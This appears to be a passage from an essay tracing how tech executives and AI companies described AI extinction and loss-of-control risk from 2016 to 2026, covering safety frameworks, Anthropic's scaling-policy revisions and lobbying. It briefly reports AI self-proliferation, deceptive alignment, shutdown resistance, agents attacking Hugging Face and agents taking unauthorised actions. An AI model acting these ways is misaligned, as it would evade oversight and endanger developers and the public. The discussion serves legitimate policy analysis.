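Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, often called AI more profound than fire or electricity. When pressed about fire in 2018, he remarked that "it kills people, too" (Prakash, 2023, *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be ‘more profound’*). The comparison implies danger but is also reassuring, because people learned to manage fire.

Interviewers asked harder questions after ChatGPT's release. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. When a podcast host asked Pichai whether AI could destroy humanity, he replied that there was "a spectrum of possibilities" and that this was "in one of the possibility ranges". *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Pichai would not order a pause at Google because he thought it would achieve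 little if others carried on, and he saw no effective way to stop everyone without involving governments.

Pichai's most direct remark came a few weeks later on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. In the main broadcast, according to Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*, he discussed fake videos and disinformation and acknowledged that people in his field call these models a "black box" because they do not fully understand them. In a separate segment, mostly behind a paywall, interviewer Scott Pelley asked about the downsides, and Pichai answered that "at some point" humanity "loses control of the technology it's developing". Pelley's voice-over then explained this as a loss of control over disinformation and fake images.

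*A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk*, from the AI industry newsletter Obsolete, includes the exchange and says it is unclear whether Pelley was summarising what Pichai said next or guessing at his meaning. If Pelley was guessing, Google's chief executive named loss of control on American television, but viewers heard a comment about fake pictures. In either case, the answer was unscripted, and Google did not base a policy on it.

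DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, its co-founder Shane Legg and its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, signed the extinction statement in May 2023, but Pichai did not. Hassabis had sounded more relaxed on the same *60 Minutes* programme, when he answered a question about the pace of change by saying that people were "an infinitely adaptable species" and would adjust to AI as they had to smartphones. That answer does not contradict the statement he signed, because it was about adapting to new technology and not about the risk of extinction.

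In a comparison of AI companies updated in late 2025, the Future of Life Institute judged that DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews, while Google's leaders do not and Google's communications rarely do. The institute is not neutral, since it organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but the quotations it collected support the contrast. Hassabis said the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. Pichai said at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, "The biggest risk could be missing out."

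### From evaluating extreme risks to a company policy

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), published in the same month as the extinction statement, proposed testing AI models for harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also included the "widespread disempowerment" of publics, governments and other human-led organisations among these harms. About half of its 21 authors worked at DeepMind. Others came from OpenAI, Anthropic and universities, and one, Paul Christiano, had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

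"Model evaluation for extreme risks" called for two kinds of test. The first would measure dangerous capabilities. The paper listed nine, including cyberattacks, deception, help with weapons and "self-proliferation", in which a model breaks out of its environment, earns money, rents computers and runs copies of itself. The second would measure whether a model tends to pursue goals nobody gave it, seek power, resist being shut down or collude with other AI systems against people. The paper recommended that, until tests of the second kind gave strong assurance, developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, "assuming misuse and/or misalignment".

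This was far more specific than anything in Google's 2018 principles. Shevlane and colleagues wrote that developers should delay or pause training if results were worrying, and should avoid firm promises to customers and investors about when a particular model will be released. The paper had authors from several institutions, but it did not commit any of those institutions to follow its recommendations.

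Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) set "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. These are thresholds at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra precautions. The company aimed to test its models each time their effective computing power grew sixfold, and after every three months of further fine-tuning. If a model neared a threshold before the precautions were ready, the company would halt deployment or development, or add other protocols.

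The autonomy threshold describes a model that can acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware, which is nearly the same as self-proliferation in the 2023 paper. In the framework, though, DeepMind classed this ability under "the misuse of AI models", as a danger "if misused or supported" by well-equipped bad actors. It classed the full automation of AI research the same way, though it warned that this could set off "hyperbolic growth" in capabilities. Misaligned AI, meaning systems "acting adversarially against humans", appears only in a list of possible future work.

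DeepMind had some reason to leave loss of control for later in its framework. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, wrote that the framework complemented separate research on alignment, and that the severe risks were "beyond the reach of present-day models". Tests for a model's tendencies were also less developed than tests for its abilities. Still, OpenAI had published a framework five months earlier in which the highest grade for autonomy described a model that people could barely control. DeepMind had also already described loss of control fully in a paper for researchers and policymakers, which Dafoe co-wrote, but it postponed the problem in the policy that committed the company to act.

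In February 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides goals that differ from the ones its developers intended. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported that Google removed those 2018 pledges on the same day. The company was now more explicit about the risks from its AI systems but less restrictive about how people could use them. The September 2025 version of the framework addressed "harmful manipulation" and, as Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported, models that resist shutdown. Google DeepMind (2025) added a further kind of threshold to the framework in April 2026.

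Google was still expressing both ambition and caution in 2026. In April, Pichai told *60 Minutes* that America must develop AI "boldly and responsibly", according to Business Today's *Sundar Pichai's AI warning* (2026). In September, Google announced that it would not yet release its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, to the public, as Digital Journal reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Delaying a flagship product costs money, so the delay is better evidence of concern than any of Pichai's interviews.

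### Microsoft's two answers

Microsoft set out its early views in *The Future Computed* (2018), a book with a foreword by its president, Brad Smith, and its head of AI research, Harry Shum. The book's six principles were fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Like Google's principles of the same year, they suited a company selling software to hospitals, banks and governments, which wanted to know whether a system would discriminate or break down.

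By 2023 Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and built OpenAI's technology into its search engine. That February, a CBS interviewer asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about warnings that AI could go wrong in a way that is "lights out for humanity". The interviewer admitted to feeling a little silly for asking, but Nadella replied, "Runaway AI, if it happens, it's a real problem". He proposed using powerful models first in settings where people are "unambiguously, unquestionably" in charge, while making the models safer and easier to explain.

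In June, *WIRED* asked him whether he agreed with Altman that superintelligence was coming. He replied that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". He said the industrial revolution had come much later to the parts of the world where he grew up than to the West, and that AGI could mean abundance for eight billion people.

In February, when CBS asked Nadella about a disaster, he put human control first. In June, when *WIRED* asked when AGI would arrive, he welcomed an early arrival without making control a condition. The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, since someone can fear a runaway machine and still welcome one that stays under control. But whether control can be kept is the main point in dispute, and his second answer assumes it can.

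Microsoft's other statements that spring were closer to the February answer. In May, Smith published *Governing AI*, which proposed "safety brakes" for AI systems that run critical infrastructure such as electricity grids, and licences for developers of the most capable models. The word "brakes" suggests a familiar kind of failure, such as a lift slipping, but the proposal allows for the possibility that people might need to take control back from a machine. Days later Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement. Bill Gates signed too, though he had held no formal role at the company since 2020.

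Microsoft put more public emphasis on control in November 2025, when it announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", its term for very capable systems that stay subordinate to people. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI and another co-founder of DeepMind, leads the team and talks about containing superintelligence.

### Meta, Amazon and Nvidia

In 2016 an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, whether fear of an AI takeover was "valid" or "hysterical", and he chose "more hysterical". He argued that machines serve people by default "unless we really mess something up". He compared the worriers to someone in the 1800s fretting that planes might one day crash, and said that people built planes first and then made flight safe. He also thought fear could do harm by holding back self-driving cars, which would prevent deaths on the road, and AI that would help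 doctors diagnose disease.

By April 2024 Zuckerberg was more careful, saying that nothing he or others were working on "in the next year" was "in the ballpark" of existential risk. According to Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, that answer shows some movement towards taking the possibility seriously. The time limit supports this reading, because he had set none in 2016. In a podcast the same year, he called deception by AI systems one of the "longer-term theoretical risks". He worried more about an "untrustworthy actor", such as a hostile government, having a very powerful AI to itself, and he thought that concern about bioweapons made sense. Nick Clegg, who ran global affairs at Meta, called the wider debate a "moral panic".

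Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, follows the same division. It covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and Meta uses it to assess whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. Meta would withhold release of a model that reaches the "high" threshold and stop developing one that reaches the "critical" threshold. The framework has no category for a model that acts against its developers' wishes. Even so, publishing conditions for stopping development was a change for Meta, whose chief executive had called such fears hysterical.

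Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, said in 2018 that a "general AI overlord that subjugates us or kills us all" was "overhyped" and not something to worry about. In December 2023 he said that AI tools were "much more likely to help us and save us" than to "hurt us and destroy us". Obsolete treats the second remark as a repetition of the first, but Bezos concedes more in it, because he compares the likelihood of the two outcomes instead of dismissing the harmful one. Andy Jassy, who had succeeded him as chief executive, told shareholders in April 2024 that the benefits of generative AI would "astound us all" and did not mention extinction.

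Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips are used to train most advanced models, expressed the least concern. In a November 2023 profile in the *New Yorker*, he said of a robot that sorted coloured blocks, "I know how it works, so there's nothing there." He compared the software to a microwave oven and said he had never worried about the technology. Seven months earlier, Pichai had said on television that nobody fully understood the technology. Huang was right in that engineers know how they train a model and how a chip runs it. But they cannot trace why a large model gives one answer and not another, which supports Pichai's point, and worries about loss of control are about the model's behaviour.

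Huang was less relaxed when an audience member asked him about risk. He described a "doomsday" AI that teaches itself and starts "making decisions on its own", then said that no AI "should be able to learn without a human in the loop". Obsolete points out that he may have meant either that this could never happen or that nobody should allow it. If he meant the second, he was asking for a safeguard against the danger he had just dismissed.

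### The case for not worrying yet

Zuckerberg and Huang offered more comparisons than arguments. Yann LeCun gave more detailed reasons. He founded Meta's AI research laboratory in 2013 and shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the methods behind modern AI. In 2024 he called the idea of an existential threat from AI "complete B.S." and argued that people didn't need to worry about superintelligence until researchers had at least "a hint of a design" for something more intelligent than a house cat.

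LeCun gave a technical reason for thinking that no such design existed. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each based on the tokens before it. Suppose every token has a probability *e* of making the answer wrong, and later tokens can't correct the error. An answer of *n* tokens is then right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which is less than 1% for an error rate of 1% and 500 tokens. He also argued that language models lack a model of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan, all of which cats have. He concluded that larger language models would not reach human-level intelligence.

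In a 2019 essay in *Scientific American*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador also argued that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. In their view, social animals evolved that desire because it helped them survive and breed. Machines did not evolve this way, so they would have the desire only if someone built it in.

LeCun also proposed a way to keep future systems safe. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he sketched a machine that predicts the results of possible actions and chooses those with the lowest "cost". Engineers would fix part of that cost in advance, and the machine could not retrain it. Guardrails built into the fixed part would apply to every plan the machine made. He thought engineers would refine these guardrails step by step, as they had done to make jet engines reliable.

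Together these arguments make a reasonable case. In 2016 the most impressive AI could only play Go, and anyone who predicted each year until 2024 that the next year's models would not seize power would have been right every time. Engineers can't easily fix faults in a machine that nobody has designed, and people could die if useful medical or driving systems were delayed. Amodei and colleagues themselves complained in 2016 that discussion of extreme scenarios lacked precision.

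The error calculation has held up worst because it assumes that mistakes are independent and permanent. A model that runs its own code can read the error message and try again. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 kept going for days, which is hard to explain if errors compound at every step. They also didn't need a cat's understanding of the physical world to break into a computer network.

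LeCun's point about motives applies to fears of a resentful machine, but Altman's 2015 scenario required only a capable machine with people in its way, not a desire to dominate. The guardrails would also be objectives, and two of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* arise from objectives that looked sensible to their designers. LeCun may be right that engineers can improve guardrails by trial and error, but the comparison with flight holds only while failures are small enough to learn from. After a plane crash, investigators can study the wreckage and engineers can fix other planes, whereas in the worst version of losing control of AI, nobody would get a second attempt.

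### Business models and laboratory founders

| Company | Main commercial interest in AI by 2024 | Origin of its leading AI work | Leaders who named extinction or loss of control as a danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Its own mostly closed models, advertising and cloud computing | DeepMind, whose founders aimed at AGI | Hassabis, Legg and Ibrahim; Pichai briefly |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing and software built on OpenAI's models | OpenAI, as investor and partner | Scott; Nadella in February 2023 |
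| Meta | Advertising, with models that anyone can download | A research laboratory founded by LeCun | None; Zuckerberg and LeCun argued against it |
| Amazon | Cloud computing, including access to other firms' models | In-house teams, and a large investment in Anthropic | None; Bezos called it overhyped |
| Nvidia | Chips for almost every AI developer | In-house research | None; Huang mentioned it and dismissed it |

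Commercial interest explains part of this pattern. Once Meta lets people download a model, it can't take the model back or switch it off, so admitting that the model might act against human wishes would undermine the decision to release it. Nvidia gains whenever anyone trains a larger model and would lose sales if governments slowed training. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can warn of danger and present its control over access as part of the solution.

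Zuckerberg called fear of AI hysterical in 2016, seven years before Meta released its Llama language models, so he did not invent his doubts about the risk to defend them. Business interests explain even less of the difference between Amazon and Microsoft. Both sell cloud computing, and each invested billions of dollars in a laboratory whose leaders warned of extinction, but only Microsoft had a senior executive who signed the statement.

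The views of the laboratories' founders seem to explain the companies' statements better than their business models do. Google and Meta both earn most of their revenue from advertising, and both hired leading researchers a decade before ChatGPT. Google bought DeepMind, whose co-founder Shane Legg had in 2011 called AI his number one risk for the century, while Meta hired Yann LeCun, who thought such talk misguided. Each company's later language resembles the views of the scientists it started with. However, executives may have picked scientists whose opinions they already liked, and five companies are too few to show whether the scientists shaped the language.

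Recent changes at Meta are consistent with both explanations. In mid-2025 Zuckerberg set up a new laboratory to pursue superintelligence, and wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would need to be careful about which models it released openly. In November LeCun announced that he was leaving to start his own company. Meta's language thus became more cautious as its commitment to open models weakened and its most prominent sceptic lost influence, and it is impossible to tell from the timing which mattered more.

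Amazon's and Nvidia's public statements changed less. Amazon published a framework in February 2025 with thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, but its leaders did not discuss extinction. Nvidia's Huang continued to object to those who did, complaining on a podcast in January 2026 that well-respected people had done a lot of damage with end-of-the-world stories about AI.

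## Anthropic, from a quiet start to published warnings, 2021 to 2024

Dario Amodei, who had co-written the paper about the cleaning robot while at Google, left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. He had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and she its vice-president of safety and policy. According to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*, at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them.

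In May 2021, Anthropic (2021) introduced itself as "an AI safety and research company" that would develop "steerable, interpretable, and robust" AI systems. It planned to make large models more reliable, find ways to understand how they work, and use more human feedback in building them. The announcement did not mention catastrophe, loss of control or extinction. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) linked the company's purpose to the harmful biases that language models absorb from the internet.

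Some of the investors would already have known about the risks of AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led the $124 million funding round, had helped to found the Future of Life Institute. The Center for Emerging Risk Research also invested. When Anthropic raised another $580 million in April 2022, it still described its work as making systems "more steerable, robust, and interpretable".

### "Core Views on AI Safety"

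Anthropic's essay *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, begins with the speed of AI progress. In the mid-2010s, some of the founders noticed that larger models were consistently more capable. The computing power used to train the largest models was growing tenfold a year. In 2019, several of the founders developed "scaling laws", which predict how much a model will improve with more computing power and data.

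Some abilities, such as logical reasoning or handling images as well as text, had seemed like possible "walls" that would stop progress, but by 2023 models had got past several of these. Training a leading model also cost far less than building the Large Hadron Collider, so companies could afford to spend much more. Anthropic concluded that AI might match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks within a decade. It thought this general picture was more likely than not, but conceded that its own work might have biased its judgment.

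Anthropic then argued that nobody knew how to make such systems reliably safe. People would struggle to supervise a system much more competent than they are, just as a chess beginner can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves. If the system's goals conflicted with theirs, the consequences "could be dire". OpenAI's Superalignment team made nearly the same argument four months later. Anthropic also feared that rapid progress would disrupt economies and start races in which companies or countries deploy systems they can't trust. A catastrophe could then come from a system that pursued dangerous goals or made an innocent mistake when the stakes were high.

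The company did not claim to know how hard the problem would be. It described three scenarios and its own role in each.

| Scenario | How hard safety turns out to be | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing training methods are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption | Speed up beneficial uses and help policymakers with the disruption |
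| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Find safe ways to train powerful systems and spread them |
| Pessimistic | People cannot control a system broadly more capable than themselves | Gather evidence of this and sound the alarm, so that governments and others can prevent the development of dangerous AI |

Anthropic gave no probabilities. It warned that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until AI became very powerful, because a deceptive model could pass the same tests as a safe one. It said it should therefore act as though the pessimistic scenario might be true unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

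None of this obviously justifies building powerful models, but Anthropic argued that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models, so safety researchers needed access to the most capable ones. It acknowledged a "difficult trade-off", since its research could also speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the essay, Matuschak found it unpersuasive because it did not discuss the incentives of the founders, funders or employees, all of whom would be under great pressure to go faster. The omission matters because Anthropic was already in the business that this part of its argument supports.

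### Why 2023 and not 2021

Anthropic said its motto had been "show, don't tell", and that it was speaking now because "more people have become aware of AI progress". By this account, the timing had more to do with public awareness than with a change in the company's beliefs. ChatGPT had come out just over three months earlier.

This history doesn't fit well with the simplest form of the sincere-updating explanation, that public statements changed because beliefs did. Many of the founders had thought since 2019 that very rapid progress was likely, and Amodei had been writing about AI accidents since 2016. They did update somewhat, growing more confident as models kept improving past the points where progress had been expected to stall. But they were already worried enough in 2021 to start a company devoted to safety, and they published no warning reflecting that level of concern for nearly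 two years.

Anthropic also had a product to sell by 2023. It released its language model, Claude, on 14 March, six days after the essay. Anthropic had presented itself as a research group and needed to explain why it was now selling a chatbot, and the essay gave a reason. But it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. This is evidence against a publicity motive, because a company mainly interested in attention would probably have released it.

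Competition for funding explains the timing less well. Anthropic raised $704 million in its first two rounds while saying almost nothing in public about catastrophic risks. It may have needed more investors in 2023, after Microsoft committed billions more to OpenAI that January. But when Anthropic announced its next round in May, it promoted practical features, such as Claude's ability to read hundreds of pages at once, alongside its work on alignment.

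Recruitment was a motive throughout, and Amodei has been open about it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, so that those companies will copy the practice, and calls this a "Race to the Top". However, the 2021 announcement also advertised jobs but contained no warning, so recruitment can't explain why the language changed in 2023. It seems most likely that the founders had held these views for years and published them once ChatGPT had given them an audience and Claude's release had made silence harder to justify.

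### A warning with conditions attached

In "Core Views" Anthropic said it would soon commit to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. It made that commitment that September in its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). The policy covered "large scale devastation" caused directly by an AI model, whether through misuse or because the model acted against its designers' intentions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own frameworks.

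Anthropic modelled the policy on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The company had to test its models for dangerous abilities and, if one crossed a capability threshold, apply the safeguards of the matching AI Safety Level, or ASL. For example, a model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon would need ASL-3 safeguards, which include stronger protection against theft and against misuse by customers.

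Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards weren't ready. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's response to the British government, called its commitment to pause or delay "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

The policy was a much stronger statement than the essay, because outsiders could later ask whether a model had crossed a threshold and what the company had done about it. But Anthropic ran the tests and judged the results itself. It had also left the levels above ASL-3, which would apply to the most dangerous systems, largely undefined. Anthropic compared this to "building the airplane while flying it", and promised to write the ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. Six days after the policy came out, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, so a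 conditional promise to stop training evidently did not deter a large investor.

### "Machines of Loving Grace"

In October 2024, less than three weeks after Altman's "The Intelligence Age", Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace", a long essay about the benefits of AI. It describes systems more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which he thought might exist as early as 2026. He expected millions of copies working at once to make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years. He also discussed mental illness, poverty, democracy and the future of work.

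Amodei said he had previously concentrated on risks because market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas people's choices could still greatly change the risks. He therefore thought he could achieve more by talking about risks. He also wanted to avoid sounding like a propagandist for his own product or a prophet leading people to salvation. He now stressed the benefits because, he argued, fear could motivate people but they also needed hope and something to work towards.

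The essay also helped Anthropic's image. Amodei began by objecting that people saw him as a pessimist or "doomer", a reputation that could put off customers and recruits. He still presented the risks as the main obstacle to the future he described. That summer, Anthropic had also discussed catastrophic risk in its letters about SB 1047, a Californian bill. Amodei's interest in medicine was long-standing. He had trained as a biologist and, by his own later account, joined AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up the search for treatments.

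### What became of the promise to pause

The revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect in the same month as Amodei's essay, restated Anthropic's commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic also admitted some small lapses in the policy's first year, such as completing one set of tests three days late. The company later loosened several parts of the policy.

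| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to survive and copy itself no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically, but prompts more testing and faster preparation. The longest interval between full tests grows from three months to six. |
| March 2025 | Anthropic drops its commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it develops models at the current one. |
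| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic applies ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. |
| February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites the policy and no longer promises to pause regardless of what its competitors do. |
| April 2026 | Anthropic clarifies that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. |

Anthropic (2026) said it rewrote the policy in February partly because it was hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests did not prove that the risk was high, and by the time longer laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available. The company also complained that governments had been slow to act, and that some safeguards for later models might be impossible for one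 company to achieve alone. It could have defined the missing levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, keeps a promise to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk but it has not yet matched them.

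The promise therefore applies when nobody can catch up or when every rival is also being careful, the situations where stopping would set Anthropic back least. It does not cover a close race with a careless rival, which is the kind of race Anthropic warned about in 2023. The company's definition of catastrophic risk now explicitly includes "existential threats".

Anthropic's defence is that the overall danger depends on every developer. It argues that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument is reasonable, but it also applied in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise despite already having strong competitors.

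*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. The post argues that Anthropic broke with this when it released Claude 3 Opus and later models, without clearly acknowledging a change, and that people should treat it more like an ordinary frontier developer. It also cites Anthropic's commitment in "Core Views" to act as though the pessimistic scenario might be true.

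The timing of the 2026 rewrite gives critics a further argument, because Anthropic withdrew its broadest promise shortly before keeping it might have become burdensome. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company had written that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic told prospective shareholders it had met the threshold for accelerated AI research, based on what it expected from future models.

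But Anthropic has paused some work without that promise. It suspended some training and evaluations around the start of September 2026 after finding that its agents had taken unauthorised actions, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026). On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would hold back its latest model for six weeks and limit employees' use of it while researchers improved the safeguards. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as calling such delays "costly" and reports that he might extend this one.

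Like Google's delay of Gemini 4 Argon, these pauses are real evidence of concern, especially from a company preparing to sell shares. But they are much easier to accept than an open-ended halt, and Anthropic alone decides when they end. Amodei still considers stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable". He has instead asked for legislation that could let a federal body decide when developers must pause training.

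## What companies told governments, 2016 to 2023

In June 2016, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the US president, asked the public how the country should prepare for AI. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) listed "the safety and control issues for AI" as a topic, so companies had a direct invitation to discuss loss of control. OSTP received 161 responses, ranging from one line to long technical essays (White House, 2016).

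### The answers to the White House in 2016

In its response to OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Google called AI "not a speculative science-fiction technology but a practical software engineering tool". It complained that many discussions focused on "potential long-term implications and theoretical edge cases", and said researchers had many questions to answer before society would face such hypothetical ones. Google wanted to protect open publication, direct research towards "tangible problems" such as bias, and bring a wider range of people into the field. It asked for caution on regulation and wanted existing agencies and self-regulatory bodies to be in charge.

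Microsoft said more about control, describing work by Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher, on systems that fail safely. Because nobody can model every way a system might go wrong, Horvitz looked for methods that would also help with unforeseen failures. A system could choose a cautious action, even if that meant giving up some possible benefit, or watch its own performance for anomalies and call a person for help. Engineers could also run several different models on the same problem. Microsoft also suggested testing AI in stages before using it in safety-critical settings, as drug companies test medicines. But its main example was a car that nudges an inattentive driver, and the worries it listed were lost jobs, biased decisions and the concentration of power.

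IBM wrote about trust and, according to FedScoop's *Experts*, wanted best practices that included "alignment with social norms and values", accountability for algorithms and protection of personal information. IBM probably didn't mean "alignment" as AI researchers now use the word, since it listed this next to obeying existing laws.

Toyota was worried about reliability. It calculated that its cars travel about a trillion miles a year, so even if only 1% of driving is difficult, an automated system would have to handle 10 billion difficult miles. It was less worried about control, because its engineers would give the system a fixed set of options and a mathematical function for scoring them, and the system could not go beyond the options or change the function.

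MIRI, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, explained in its own answer why a fixed function might not be reassuring. It quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who argued that if a machine controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the other *n* − *k* to extreme values. One of those variables may be something people care about. In this account, the danger is that the machine pursues its programmed goal "all too well", so preventing it from changing the goal doesn't help. Toyota's fixed set of options does help, but only when the task is narrow enough for engineers to specify the options in advance.

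Google, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute all cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a June 2016 paper that used a cleaning robot as its example. Google presented it as rigorous engineering research rather than speculation. MIRI recommended it because the same problems would probably arise in more advanced systems. The Future of Life Institute wrote that safety would become a matter of "existential importance" if machines came to exceed human abilities, and wanted at least 5% of AI funding to go to safety and related research. Google's policy staff therefore knew of the research on loss of control but presented only its near-term side, much as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had done.

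Many people without a product to sell took a similar view. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory wrote that failures in practical AI would be "limited, controllable, and repairable". Henry Lieberman of MIT called Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings overblown. In 2016, a company could leave out loss of control and still be close to mainstream engineering opinion.

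Columbus Research, a small San Diego firm that made software for schools and robots, came closer to describing loss of control than Google or Microsoft did. It warned that a well-meaning researcher experimenting on rented computers "could unleash rogue systems" that were hard to stop, and asked, "What happens if there is a mistake made? Who would know?" It suggested that the government might register some kinds of AI developers, or that cloud providers might watch for such systems. OpenAI proposed something similar to another part of the US government seven years later.

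The White House's October 2016 report was closer to Google's position. It accepted what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) nevertheless called the result "very promising", because officials had acknowledged the debate and recommended research on longer-term capabilities.

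### Standards and the EU's AI Act, 2018 to 2022

More AI companies responded to later American consultations. NITRD (2018), the programme that coordinates federal computing research, listed OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM among those who answered a request about the government's research plans. The privacy group EPIC (2020) published notes that appear to summarise these answers by theme. The first four themes are bias, the workforce, transparency and evidence-based policy, and Microsoft appears under bias. OpenAI and Google also commented in June 2019, when NIST, the US standards agency, was planning its work on AI.

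In January 2023 NIST, a US federal agency, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. It advised organisations to safely stop developing or using a system where "catastrophic risks are present", and to be able to shut down systems that departed from their intended function. AI executives made headlines with some of the same language that May.

In April 2021, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a binding law whose strictest rules for permitted systems applied to "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or marking exams. A general model such as GPT-3 was hard to classify because people could use it for both high-risk tasks and low-risk ones, such as writing a poem. Lawmakers began to consider treating general-purpose systems as high-risk whatever their use, which would have required developers to meet standards for transparency, traceability and human oversight.

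In a seven-page paper sent to EU officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued against classing GPT-3 itself as high-risk. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote, though it acknowledged that people could use the model in high-risk ways. Perrigo obtained the paper through freedom-of-information requests for *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). Three OpenAI employees had raised the same concern in Brussels that June. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for the heaviest duties to fall on companies that put a model to a high-risk use, rather than those that built it.

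OpenAI also asked for specific changes:

- It wanted lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work, and to rely on labelling instead.
- It wanted exemptions for modest uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a teacher to check.
- It wanted to be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a new official assessment.

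The last request made sense for safety, because a slow approval process could leave a known fault in place. The first two mainly reduced the company's obligations. The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and put fewer duties on "foundation models", large models that others can adapt to many tasks. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

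OpenAI objected to rules that might cover "all our general purpose AI systems" the month after it finished training GPT-4. It was therefore asking for lighter treatment for a model that was more capable than GPT-3 and that the officials had not yet seen. A company can believe that some future machine might cause human extinction and still argue that GPT-3 isn't high-risk, but OpenAI's objection was not limited to GPT-3.

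### Two weeks in May 2023

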